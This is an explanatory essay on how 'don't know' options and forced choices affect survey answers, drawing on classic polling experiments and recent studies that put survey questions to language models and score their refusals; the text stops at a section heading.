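# Forced Choice and Nonresponse in Surveys: Lessons for Measuring AI Preferences

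## How questions are put to people and to language models

A closed question is a survey question with a fixed list of answers. Most opinion polls consist of closed questions because the replies are easy to count and compare. Researchers have recently begun putting the same questions to large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to reply to written requests. They want to find out what the models value, prefer or judge to be right.

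These questions raise a problem that survey researchers have argued about for sixty years. Some respondents have no opinion, and others have one that fits none of the listed answers. In a forced-choice question, they must still pick a substantive answer, meaning one that takes a position. The questionnaire's designer can instead add an opt-out option, such as "don't know", which lets respondents decline. Survey researchers use the term item nonresponse for cases where someone takes part in a survey but gives no substantive answer to one of its questions.

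### One question in five forms

Suppose that a polling firm wants to know how many people support a tax on sugary drinks. It could ask in any of these ways:

| Form | Wording | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Do you favour or oppose a tax on sugary drinks? | Favour; oppose |
| With an opt-out option | The same | Favour; oppose; don't know |
| With a neutral option | The same | Favour; oppose; tax and no tax are equally good |
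| Agree/disagree | There should be a tax on sugary drinks. | Agree; disagree |
| With a filter question | Do you have an opinion on a tax on sugary drinks? (If yes:) Do you favour or oppose it? | No opinion; or favour, oppose |

A forced choice can have more than two answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave dozens of language models the Swiss voting-advice questionnaire Smartvote. Smartvote's policy questions offer four answers (yes, rather yes, rather no, no), with no neutral answer and no option to decline.

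The neutral option is a substantive answer, although some respondents surely use it to mean "don't know". It fits someone who thinks a proposed tax would do as much good as harm, but not someone who has never heard of the tax. A question with a neutral option and no opt-out option therefore still forces a choice.

The agree/disagree form gives only one side of the argument. Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The firm will count them as supporters of the tax here, and as opponents if it reverses the statement. The filter question puts the invitation to decline first.

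Researchers measure how much a question's form affects answers with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different versions of the question. Because the halves come from the same population, any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the form.

### Answers from people without opinions

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes four stages in answering a question: the respondent works out what the question is about, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, uses them to reach a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the listed answers. Problems arise when the respondent retrieves few or no relevant beliefs and feelings.

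The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that a large part of the public has no opinion on many policy questions, and that many of these people answer anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Converse drew on a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been better predictors.

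Converse proposed that on such a question some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random. He tested this on the statement that government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Under his model, anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 must have been answering at random, so this group's answers in 1958 and 1960 should not correlate. Those who stayed on the same side would be a mix of people with opinions and people who gave the same answer twice by chance. From the proportions of each, the model predicted a correlation of 0.47 for them. The actual correlations were 0.004 for those who changed sides and 0.49 for those who did not. Converse estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on the statement. The model fitted his other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their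 minds.

Converse thought it absurd to suppose that the "random" people understood the question and were evenly torn, since that would require one group with firm views, another in perfect balance, and nobody in between. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered a less extreme rival account, in which people answer from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. Their answers may then change from one interview to the next even though each rests on something they think. Unstable answers alone do not show which account is right.

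In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick shifted attention from what respondents know to how much effort they make. Considering a question carefully takes effort, and some people settle for an answer that is good enough, which Krosnick called satisficing. This is more likely when the question is hard or the respondent has little motivation or ability for the task. In weak satisficing, respondents still search their memory and weigh what they find, but incompletely or with bias. They may choose the first listed answer that seems reasonable, which produces a response-order effect (a change in answers caused only by the order of the options), or agree with whatever a statement asserts. In strong satisficing, respondents skip retrieval and judgment altogether. They may choose an answer that seems safe, such as keeping things as they are, giving every item in a list the same rating, or saying "don't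 know", or they may choose at random. The theory concerns human effort, so researchers have had to test separately whether language models show the same response patterns.

The two theories give opposite advice on whether to offer a "don't know" option. Suppose first that 60 per cent of the public have a view on the drinks tax, that 70 per cent of these favour it, and that everyone else flips a coin when pressed. A forced-choice question will show 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 per cent in favour. A "don't know" option would remove the coin flips, leaving 70 per cent in favour among those who give an opinion.

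Now suppose that everyone has a view, but 40 per cent choose "don't know" because they are tired of the interview. The forced-choice figure is then the right one, and offering "don't know" loses two fifths of the sample. If the tired people mostly oppose the tax, it also makes support look higher than it is. The dispute therefore depends on what people who decline would have said if they had to choose, and whether those answers would be better than chance. American researchers tried to establish this with a series of split-ballot experiments.

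### Reasons for declining

People decline for other reasons besides ignorance and fatigue, and language models add a reason of their own:

- The respondent has no view, and may never have thought about a drinks tax.
- The respondent finds tax and no tax equally good, but the list has no neutral option. Where it has one, this person can give a substantive answer.
- It depends. The respondent would favour the tax if the money went to school meals and oppose it otherwise.
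- The question is unclear. Does fruit juice count?
- The respondent has a view and is unwilling to share it.
- The respondent is a model whose developer trained it not to give opinions on such topics.

If "don't know" is the only such option, the analyst cannot separate these afterwards. Offering separate options helps only if the analysis keeps them separate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models both "equal preference" and "depends" as answers to value questions, then counted the two together as neutrality and left both out of the rankings. But "equal preference" ranks two values equally, while "depends" leaves their order open until someone supplies more detail. The models also used the two answers differently. Gemma-3-4B chose "equal preference" in about 70 per cent of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends".

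Trained refusals are the hardest to interpret, because they can look like modesty or ignorance. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models for percentages about the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, declined for Kamala Harris, saying "I aim to avoid making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes". It did not refuse for Donald Trump, so a general lack of information about the election is unlikely to explain the refusal.

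*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer case from MMLU, an exam-style test whose questions have right answers. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question on moral scenarios. Yet the probabilities it gave to the answer letters scored far better than its written replies, so ignorance alone cannot explain the refusals.

### Surveying a model

*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the procedure into four stages: input, model, output and evaluation. The input is a prompt, the text the model receives. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the prompt contained a general instruction, the question, and a list of lettered options. The mildest instruction was to select one of the options. Stricter versions were to give only a single letter, or to start with one.

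Researchers also edit the questions to keep models from refusing. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) used questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. It left out items on income, health and personal experience, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life". These edits may well bring in more answers, but a person asked about their own life and a model asked about human life are answering different questions.

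A researcher can infer a model's answer from the probabilities it computes before it writes anything. A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after the drinks-tax question "A" (favour) gets a probability of 0.12 and "B" (oppose) gets 0.04. Dividing each by their sum gives 75 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. This calculation leaves out the other 0.84, much of which may belong to "I", the first word of "I don't take positions on taxes". Santurkar and colleagues, who assembled the question set in 2023, left the letter of a listed "Refused" option out of the candidates. Wang and colleagues included it, but this still misses refusals in the model's own words.

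In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods of getting closed answers from language models. The models had to predict how a described person would respond rather than give their own preferences, but the methods work for both tasks. Three methods use token probabilities, in one case after a fixed opening such as "My answer is". Three more restrict the output to a set format that allows only valid answers, and the model either answers straight away, reasons first, or assigns a probability to every option. The last two let the model write freely and then have the same model sort its reply into the options. When software blocks every output except the listed answers, the model cannot refuse to answer, whereas a person being interviewed always can.

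Many studies collect written replies, which can differ from the option whose letter the model gives the highest probability. Replies vary from run to run because the software usually draws each token at random according to its probability, so researchers ask each question repeatedly. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten current models, twenty times each, and took the majority answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77 per cent of questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so on 15 per cent. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* treats each conversation as one respondent, on the assumption that a model resembles a collection of different agents. This is convenient for statistical analysis, but twenty runs of one model do not show how much different models disagree.

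Researchers must then sort the written replies into the listed answers. Wightman and colleagues used fixed rules, which agreed with hand labels on 97.6 per cent of 127 replies that were not a bare number. For the wordier models that Wang and colleagues studied, plain text matching sorted only 55 per cent of replies correctly. A small model they trained on hand-labelled replies reached 99 per cent.

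### What happens to refusals

Some replies fit no listed answer, and how a study handles them can change its result. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, the share of such replies ranged from 0.8 per cent for Mistral's large model to 20.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. For most comparisons, the researchers dropped the eight questions that not every model had answered. Four of the eight were also the questions that human respondents had most often left unanswered. Claude Opus 4.7 still refused 11.8 per cent of the time on the remaining questions, so it could refuse a question on one run and answer the same question with a number on the next.

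Barmettler instead excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most, at 83.6 per cent. For the models he kept, he scored each unusable reply as 50 on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). This treats a refusal as a neutral answer, though the questionnaire offered no one a neutral answer. His main finding on this questionnaire, that the models cluster to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre, held whichever value he filled in. In a study with more refusals or a smaller effect, the result might depend on that value. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* points out that excluding models may also leave those most likely to give confident figures.

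Studies can also leave out human refusals. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) removes "don't know" and "refused" from the human answers and rescales the rest to 100 per cent before comparing them with those of models. If 42 per cent of the public were for the drinks tax, 18 per cent against and 40 per cent undecided, the rescaled figures would be 70 per cent for and 30 per cent against. This gives both sides of the comparison the same options but leaves out the people who were undecided.

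In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about outcomes such as shutdown and loss of memory. Before scoring anything, he classified every reply as valid, deflection, hedge, refusal, malformed or error. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were valid. Claude Opus 4.8 gave valid answers 63.3 per cent of the time, with 18.4 per cent refusals and 14.7 per cent malformed replies. The open model Hermes gave valid answers 37.1 per cent of the time but hardly ever refused. More than half of its replies were malformed, and about a third of all its replies ran into the length limit. Counting missing answers would therefore have made Hermes look like the most reluctant of the eight models. The share of valid replies also varied with the form of the question, from 71.9 per cent when Hung asked for a rate at which one outcome trades against another to 92.3 per cent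 when he described the outcomes in graded words and looked for the point at which a model changed its choice.

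## Nine American experiments on offering "no opinion"

Much of the advice to leave "don't know" out of opinion questions goes back to *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002). The paper analysed nine experiments from three American household surveys and concluded that offering a "no opinion" option may lose real opinions without improving the remaining answers. Earlier results had been puzzling because many people chose the option when it was offered, yet removing those people seemed to change very little else.

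A question about the courts is typical. In 1974 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked half of its sample whether local courts deal "too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals". The other half heard the same question with a clause at the end inviting them to say that they did not have enough information. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report the results together with those of a repeat in 1982:

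| Answer (per cent) | 1974, no opt-out | 1974, opt-out | 1982, no opt-out | 1982, opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harshly, or about right | 15.3 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Not harshly enough | 77.9 | 60.3 | 86.2 | 76.3 |
| Don't know | 6.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 | 14.4 |
| "Not harshly enough" as a share of substantive answers | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.5 | 89.1 |

Interviewers accepted "don't know" from people who volunteered it, so even the version without the option was not a strict forced choice.

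In 1974, offering the option raised the share of people who declined to give an opinion by 22 points but hardly changed the balance between the two sides. That is hard to reconcile with Converse's model, in which people without an opinion answer at random. If the extra 22 per cent had picked a side at random when the option was missing, half of them would have said "not harshly enough", putting that answer at about 71 per cent in the first column. The actual figure was 78 per cent, a gap unlikely to arise by chance, and the 1982 figures also exceed the model's prediction. So the people who declined when they had the option probably leaned much the same way as everyone else. They need not have known anything about the courts, since someone who has never followed a trial may still feel that criminals get off lightly and answer based on that feeling.

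The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran about twenty experiments with opt-out options and published them in 1981. They also tested whether the option made the answers more useful for analysis. Random answers are unrelated to anything else a respondent says, so removing them should strengthen the correlations between attitudes. According to Krosnick's (2002) literature review, *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys*, the option significantly changed such a correlation in only three cases, strengthening two and weakening one. It never changed how attitudes varied with education, age, gender or interest in politics.

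Other findings in the review favour taking "don't know" at face value. People who know or care more about a topic decline to answer less often. When two polling organisations put similar questions to the public at about the same time, their rates of "don't know" differed in level but had a correlation of 0.67 across questions, so some topics reliably draw more of these answers than others. A 1952 study found that when more people declined a question, those who did answer it were less consistent over time, with a correlation of −0.91. A high rate of declining seems to indicate that few people have made up their minds about the topic.

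Gilljam and Granberg (1993) took a more direct approach by following the individuals who declined to give an opinion. They asked Swedes three questions about nuclear power plants. The first let respondents opt out, and 15 per cent did. The two later questions didn't offer that option, and only 3 and 4 per cent declined to answer them, so most of the people who had claimed no opinion went on to give one. Among these people, answers to the two later questions correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.82 among everyone else. Their answers also matched their votes in a referendum on nuclear power 76 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the others.

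These figures allow a rough estimate of how many decliners had an opinion. Under Converse's model, a correlation half as high as other people's implies that about half of the decliners had real opinions and the rest answered at random. The votes imply a share of about 60 per cent, since random answers would match a two-sided vote half the time and 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 50 is about 76. But the same figures would arise if nearly all the decliners had weak opinions. A 1964 experiment with students suggests this, because the opt-out option mostly attracted people who would otherwise have given moderate answers. On both readings, dropping the decliners loses information, and pressing them for an answer makes the data noisier.

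### Consistency over two months

The first of the three surveys that Krosnick and colleagues analysed was a 1989 panel run for the American National Election Studies. Interviewers spoke to 614 people and, about two months later, to 494 of them again. Interviewers offered only some respondents an opt-out. When asked which political party they identified with, 12.5 per cent of those offered the opt-out declined to answer, compared with 1.0 per cent of the others. The question was about the respondents themselves, so few of the 12.5 per cent can have lacked the information to answer it.

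If people without opinions answer at random when pressed, the group that had no opt-out option should have changed its answers more between the two interviews. It did not do so to any significant degree. That alone proves little, because a small number of random answers could easily go unnoticed among several hundred others. The researchers therefore simulated what random answers would have done to the data. With invented figures, the reasoning runs as follows:

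1. In the group with the option, 12 per cent decline. The answers of the other 88 per cent have a correlation of 0.80 between the two interviews.
2. The researcher replaces every "no opinion" with an answer drawn at random. These answers add nothing to the correlation, so it falls to about 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70.
3. The researcher compares this with the real correlation in the group without the option. If people in that group who had no opinion answered at random, it should also be near 0.70. If they answered as reliably as everyone else, it should be near 0.80.

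The simulated answers were less consistent than the answers people actually gave when they were not offered "no opinion", so the forced answers cannot all have been random.

They could still have been partly random. If half of the decliners in the example had real opinions, the correlation would be about 0.75. With about 250 people in each group, chance alone can move the difference between two correlations like these by about 0.07 in either direction, so the test could detect a difference between 0.80 and 0.70 but not between 0.80 and 0.75. The Swedish figures also suggest a share of roughly half. The simulation rules out the extreme version of Converse's model, but it is consistent with many non-attitudes.

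### A vote on preventing oil spills

The second survey grew out of the legal and economic dispute over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that struck a reef in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Researchers working for the State of Alaska wanted to estimate the damage in dollars, including the loss to people who would never visit the area. They used contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people whether they would pay a stated price for something that has no market.

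The method was controversial. In 1992 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) appointed a panel of social scientists to judge it, as Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) recount in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired the panel, and Schuman was a member. The panel accepted the method under strict conditions. Surveys should describe a specific programme with a specific cost and ask people how they would vote on it in a referendum.

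The panel also wanted these questions to include an explicit "would not vote" option, a recommendation that Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998) tested in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*. According to the 1995 working version of their paper, the panel wanted the survey to resemble a real referendum, in which people can stay at home. This advice was in some tension with another of the panel's rules, under which a high rate of nonresponse to the valuation question made a survey unreliable.

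The test used 1,182 face-to-face interviews across the United States in 1993. Interviewers spent about twenty minutes describing the spill and a plan for escort ships to guide tankers through Prince William Sound. They then named a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random for each household, and asked whether the respondent would vote for or against the plan. For 322 people they added "or would you not vote". Another 300 people heard the question without these words, and the remaining respondents received other versions of the survey.

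The option raised the share of people who gave no vote from 6.7 to 17.7 per cent. To find out where the extra decliners came from, Carson and colleagues counted all of them as votes against. Schuman had suggested this after the panel reported, as a way to keep estimates of damage cautious. If the decliners would otherwise have split like everyone else, moving them all to "against" should lower support for the plan. The table gives the share of votes for the plan at each price, with totals worked out from the same figures:

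| Votes for the plan (per cent) | No opt-out | "Would not vote" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $10 | 67.8 | 73.2 |
| Tax of $30 | 56.1 | 49.4 |
| Tax of $60 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| Tax of $120 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| All prices, decliners counted as against | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| All prices, decliners left out | 56.4 | 63.0 |

Support barely changed overall, and the difference was not significant at any single price. Carson and colleagues concluded that most people who chose "would not vote" would have voted against the plan if they had not had that option.

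If that is right, it matters a great deal how the analyst treats these people. Valuation studies commonly dropped "don't know" answers. When those answers are dropped, as in the last row of the table, support looks almost seven points higher with the option than without it, because opponents have been removed from the count. A cautious estimate of the average amount people would pay is also higher, at about $67 with the option and $57 without it, though that difference was within the range of chance.

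The sample was also too small to show where the decliners came from. If the extra 11 per cent had come from supporters and opponents in proportion to their numbers, counting them all as "against" would have lowered support by about six points. The margin of error on the comparison is about eight points either way, so the figures fit this account as well. The researchers also tested whether the same characteristics, such as income and concern for the coast, predicted both voting against and not voting. They found no significant difference between the two sets of predictors. But only 30 people counted as non-voters in that analysis, which used more than a dozen predictors, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

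The decliners here may have leaned to one side, unlike those on the courts question, because interviewers read out several arguments against the plan just before the vote. These included that it would protect only one stretch of coast and that the household might need the money for other things. Anyone who still said "for" after that was probably fairly sure. The remaining waverers would have been leaning against the plan, and "would not vote" gave them a polite way to say no. Carson and colleagues give a similar explanation and point out that their result comes from a single questionnaire. The result does not justify counting decliners as opponents in an ordinary opinion poll, where people hear one sentence and have a few seconds to answer.

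Krosnick and colleagues used the same survey to judge the quality of the answers by looking at how support for the plan changed with its price. People who have thought about the plan should be less willing to support it at $120 than at $10, while people who answer at random are equally likely to say "for" at any price. If leaving out the opt-out option had led more people to answer at random, support should have fallen less steeply in that version as the price rose. Krosnick reports that people were equally sensitive to price in both versions.

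The test is clever because it doesn't require knowing what the right opinion is, but it needs a large sample. Among people who weren't offered the option, support fell by about 34 points between the lowest and the highest price. If a ninth of those answers had been coin flips, the fall among everyone else would have been about 39 points. The test therefore had to detect a difference of four or five points between two groups, with a margin of error of roughly fifteen to twenty points. It would probably have found no difference whether or not the extra answers were random.

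Some respondents in this survey voted by secret ballot, so the interviewer did not learn their answer. The panel had worried that people would support an environmental plan to make a good impression. Respondents chose the opt-out option more often in secret than aloud. Krosnick and colleagues took this as a sign of satisficing (settling for an easy answer), because they thought people try less hard when nobody will hear what they say. But Converse had supposed that people make up opinions because they are embarrassed to have none. A secret ballot removes the embarrassment, so his account predicts the same result.

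### Tired respondents and difficult questions

In the third survey, people chose the no-opinion option more often on questions that came later in the interview. Of all the findings about who declines, this is the clearest evidence of satisficing, since people who still have opinions may well have less patience late in an interview. This assumes that the later questions were no harder or more obscure than the earlier ones.

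People who reported putting little effort into their answers also said "no opinion" more often. Cause and effect could run either way. A tired person may say "no opinion" to save work, while someone who has never thought about a topic has nothing to work out and truthfully reports little effort.

The evidence on education is ambiguous too. Across the nine experiments, the "no opinion" option was most attractive to people with the least schooling. Krosnick and colleagues used education as a measure of cognitive skill and interpreted the pattern as satisficing. But Krosnick's review lists the same pattern as evidence that "no opinion" is an honest answer, because people with less schooling are also less likely to have formed a view. The pattern was also absent from the 1982 version of the courts question, where between 11.8 and 17.6 per cent of each educational group declined when they had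 the option, with no steady trend across levels.

A model from cognitive psychology helps explain why these causes are hard to separate. As Krosnick describes it, a person first searches memory for anything relevant to the question. Someone who finds nothing can say "don't know" at once. Someone who finds something has to decide whether it is enough to support an opinion, so a "don't know" at this point comes more slowly. Experiments have found both fast and slow "don't know" answers. A slow one may come from someone who knows a lot about the subject and is torn. A fast one suggests ignorance, but a respondent who never searched their memory would answer just as fast.

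The wording of the option can also discourage people from answering. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *"No Opinion"-Filters*, found that the more strongly a filter question was worded, the more respondents expected difficult questions to follow. Someone who hears "Have you thought enough about this issue to have an opinion?" may reasonably conclude that the interviewer wants an expert, and decline, even though the next question only asks them to choose between "favour" and "oppose". Such a person has a view and is willing to make an effort, so neither of the two main theories describes them. The rate of "no opinion" on a topic therefore depends partly on how strongly the wording encourages people to decline.

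### Which totals are closer to the truth

Most readers of a poll want to know what share of the public holds a view, but none of the three surveys could show which form of question measures that share correctly. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain why this is a general problem. A researcher can check someone's reported hourly pay against the employer's records, but there are no such records for opinions. A split-ballot experiment can show that two forms of a question give different results, but usually not which form is better.

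Testing whether answers are consistent and sensitive to price avoids this problem but measures something else. If everyone who has no view on the drinks tax picks the first answer on the list whenever an interviewer presses them, their answers will be perfectly consistent from one interview to the next, but the total will still be wrong. People may also respond sensibly to a higher tax and still overstate their support at every price because they like to appear generous.

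Elections are an exception, because polls can be checked against the result. Many people tell pollsters that they do not know how they will vote, and an interviewer can then ask which candidate they lean towards. In a study of several Ohio elections that Krosnick describes, polls came closer to the actual results when the researchers counted these leanings than when they treated the undecided as having no preference. Elections are a favourable case for pressing people to answer, though, because many of the undecided will soon have to make much the same choice on the ballot. Most people who have no view on how harshly the courts treat criminals will not have to make a similar choice.

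Tests of knowledge also have right answers, and there the results are mixed. In a 1929 experiment, people took a true/false test twice. The first time they left blank whatever they did not know, and the second time they had to guess. The score was the number of right answers minus wrong ones, so blind guessing should have gained nothing on average. The scores went up, which means that people knew more than they thought. But in a 1992 study of political knowledge, some interviewers pressed harder when people said "don't know", and this produced about as many extra wrong answers as extra right ones, as guessing would on a question with two answers.

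The case against offering "don't know" thus rests on fairly small samples in which a minority declined, and its main results are failures to find a difference. It is better evidence that some people who decline have something to say than that letting them decline gains nothing. The data also come from interviews held around 1990, in which an interviewer could encourage hesitant respondents. In 2024 other researchers compared the two forms online, without an interviewer.

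## Eight policy questions asked with and without "don't know"

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 American adults whether they supported or opposed eight policies. The topics were abortion, border security, capital gains tax, the estate tax, infrastructure, the minimum wage, military service by transgender people and COVID vaccine mandates. A random half of the respondents also saw a "don't know" option below the two substantive answers. The researchers told everyone beforehand that they could skip questions.

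Elkjær and Wlezien suspected that the usual advice against offering "don't know" fails for people who know little about a policy, because they will guess if they have to answer. They registered their predictions before running the survey in late 2022.

Respondents who weren't offered a "don't know" option skipped a question 10 times out of 19,240. Those who were offered it declined to answer 2,868 times out of 19,240, or 15 per cent. An online question that merely lets people skip is therefore a forced choice in practice. But in interviews some people volunteer "don't know", as they did on the courts question.

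How often people chose "don't know" depended heavily on the topic. On the estate tax, which applies to what people leave when they die, 38.5 per cent chose it, compared with 20 per cent on capital gains tax and between about 6 and 13 per cent on the other six questions. A majority wanted to abolish the estate tax in the forced version, but when "don't know" was offered, it was the most common answer and fewer than half wanted abolition.

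Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three of the questions with the two forms swapped. One respondent, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and now had to choose, wrote to complain that the new answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

### How sure people were

After each substantive answer, respondents rated how sure they felt, from "not sure at all" to "extremely sure". Those who answered despite being offered "don't know" were more sure than those who weren't offered it. The difference was tiny on the minimum wage (0.07 standard deviations) and large on the estate tax (0.6).

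On the estate tax, average certainty rose from 3.0 to 3.39 on the four-point scale when "don't know" was offered. If it rose only because the least sure people left, the 38.5 per cent who would have declined must have averaged about 2.4 when they had to answer, between "not very sure" and "fairly sure".

Elkjær and Wlezien treat this as evidence against satisficing, since someone who declines to answer in order to save effort has no obvious reason to be less sure than other people. But Krosnick expected satisficing when a question is hard, and a question is harder for someone with a half-formed view. Such a person would feel unsure when forced to answer, even though they would not be guessing. The ratings show that decliners' opinions were weak, which fits both theories.

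### The dilution formula

Guessing should also leave a mark on the totals. Suppose that a share p of the people with opinions support a policy, and that a share g of all respondents guess between the two answers. Then:

observed support = (1 − g)p + g/2

In the earlier drinks tax example, p was 0.7 and g was 0.4, which gave 62 per cent. Guessing moves the result towards one half by g(p − ½), or 8 points in that example. It can shrink a majority but never reverse it, and it has no effect when opinion is evenly divided, however many people guess.

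If some people guess when "don't know" is missing, offering it should move the balance of opinion away from 50–50. Across the eight questions, the balance moved in that direction by an average of 1 point (p = 0.12). Chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about one time in eight. The biggest change was 3 points, on vaccine mandates (p = 0.04), but with eight questions there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one will pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck.

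The totals also allow an estimate of what the decliners would have said:

1. In the forced version, an average of 67.3 per cent of respondents chose the more popular side. With the option, 58.8 per cent of all respondents did, and about 15 per cent declined.
2. The two groups were random halves of one sample. The missing 8.5 points should therefore be people who choose the popular side when forced and decline when they can.
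3. Dividing 8.5 by 14.9, the exact percentage who declined, gives 57 per cent.

This assumes that people who give an opinion when "don't know" is offered would give the same answer without it. On that assumption, decliners' support for the popular side fell between the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss and the 69 per cent among those who gave an opinion.

The comparison with 69 per cent isn't quite fair, because much of the declining was on the two tax questions, where the popular side may have had a smaller lead. The average shift of 1 point avoids this problem because it compares each question only with itself. If 15 per cent of people cause a 1-point shift, they must be about 7 points less likely than others to pick the popular side of the same question. The fair comparison is then between 57 and about 64 per cent, which would mean that roughly half of the decliners guess. Elkjær and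 Wlezien put the share at 37 per cent, assuming that decliners with opinions hold the same mix of views as the people who answered.

Both figures are very imprecise. The average shift would have been about 2 points (15 per cent of the gap between 64 and 50) if every decliner had flipped a coin, and zero if none had. The observed shift was 1 point, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points in each direction, so even with 4,810 respondents, the survey's overall totals could not show whether all of the decliners had opinions or none did.

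### People who know little about politics

The survey ended with five factual questions about politics. Respondents who got at most one right, 18 per cent of the sample, declined 22.5 per cent of the time when they could. Those who got four or five right declined 10.7 per cent of the time. Both theories predict this difference, but they disagree about what should happen to the balance of opinion within each group. The table shows how far "don't know" moved the poorly informed group away from an even split:

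| Policy | Shift (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | 10.0 | 0.019 |
| Abortion | 7.2 | 0.012 |
| Infrastructure | 5.6 | 0.023 |
| Transgender military service | 5.0 | 0.096 |
| Minimum wage | 3.0 | 0.21 |
| Capital gains tax, border security, vaccine mandates | None in the predicted direction | |

On the five policies with a shift, the option made almost no difference to the well informed.

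The estate tax is the clearest case of guessing. In the forced version, the poorly informed split almost evenly on whether to keep the tax. When "don't know" was offered, 56 per cent of them chose it, and only 39 per cent of the rest wanted to keep the tax. If everyone who chose "don't know" had guessed when forced to answer, about 45 per cent of the group would have chosen to keep it (0.44 × 39 + 0.56 × 50). The actual figure was just under 50 per cent, and chance could explain the difference. But that figure is too far from 39 per cent for those who chose "don't know" to have shared the views of those who answered.

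The results for abortion and infrastructure are harder to trust, because guessing could hardly have produced shifts that large. Excluding the estate tax question, poorly informed people declined to answer about 18 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of those with opinions were on one side and all the decliners guessed, that side's share would fall by less than 4 points. Each version had only about 430 poorly informed people, so the margin of error is nearly 6 points. Chance probably enlarged these shifts, although the decliners may also have leaned towards the less popular side.

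Satisficing better explains the "don't know" answers of well-informed respondents. They gave about a tenth fewer substantive answers when "don't know" was offered, but the balance of opinion among those answers stayed the same on most questions. This is what we would expect if the people who chose "don't know" held the same mix of views as those who answered. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate that, without the option, only 4 per cent of the well-informed people who chose it would have guessed, compared with 73 per cent of the poorly informed. Both estimates rest on the same small shifts in the balance of opinion, so the contrast is more believable than either number.

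A small overall effect can also hide a large effect within one group. On the estate tax, the balance of opinion in the whole sample barely changed, despite the 10-point shift among the poorly informed. The poorly informed leaned more towards abolition than the well informed did and were twice as likely to decline to answer, so offering "don't know" removed many supporters of abolition along with the guesses.

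Comparisons between groups are the most vulnerable to guessing. Suppose that 75 per cent of poorly informed people with an opinion support a policy, as do 70 per cent of the well informed. If 40 per cent of the poorly informed guess, splitting evenly between support and opposition, and none of the well informed do, a forced choice will show 65 per cent support among the poorly informed and 70 per cent among the well informed, wrongly making the well informed appear more supportive. In the survey, estimates of which group was more supportive did change with the form of the question for both infrastructure and abortion. The same could happen when comparing two language models that guess at different rates.

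### When guesses lean to one side

People who guess may favour moderate answers, whereas the dilution formula assumes they choose each answer equally often. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked Americans online how much confidence they had in the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and offered half of them the option of saying they had never heard of him. This option lowered the share with "some confidence" from 34 to 20 per cent and the share with "not too much confidence" from 42 to 25 per cent. The shares with a lot of confidence or none at all were similar in both versions, so without the option, people who had never heard of Modi had apparently picked one of the two moderate answers. Similarly, when Pew asked Australians to rate Chinese universities, 47 per cent called them average without a "not sure" option and 33 per cent did with it.

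A more general formula replaces the coin toss with a share q, the proportion of guessers who choose the answer in question:

observed support = (1 − g)p + gq

If q is far from one half, forcing people to answer can push the total in either direction and even create a majority that doesn't exist among people with opinions. An ordinary question gives only the total, so the analyst cannot work out q without a follow-up question or another assumption. But if a question is about something that doesn't exist, nobody can have a prior opinion of it, so g is 1 and the total equals q.

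### Opinions about laws that do not exist

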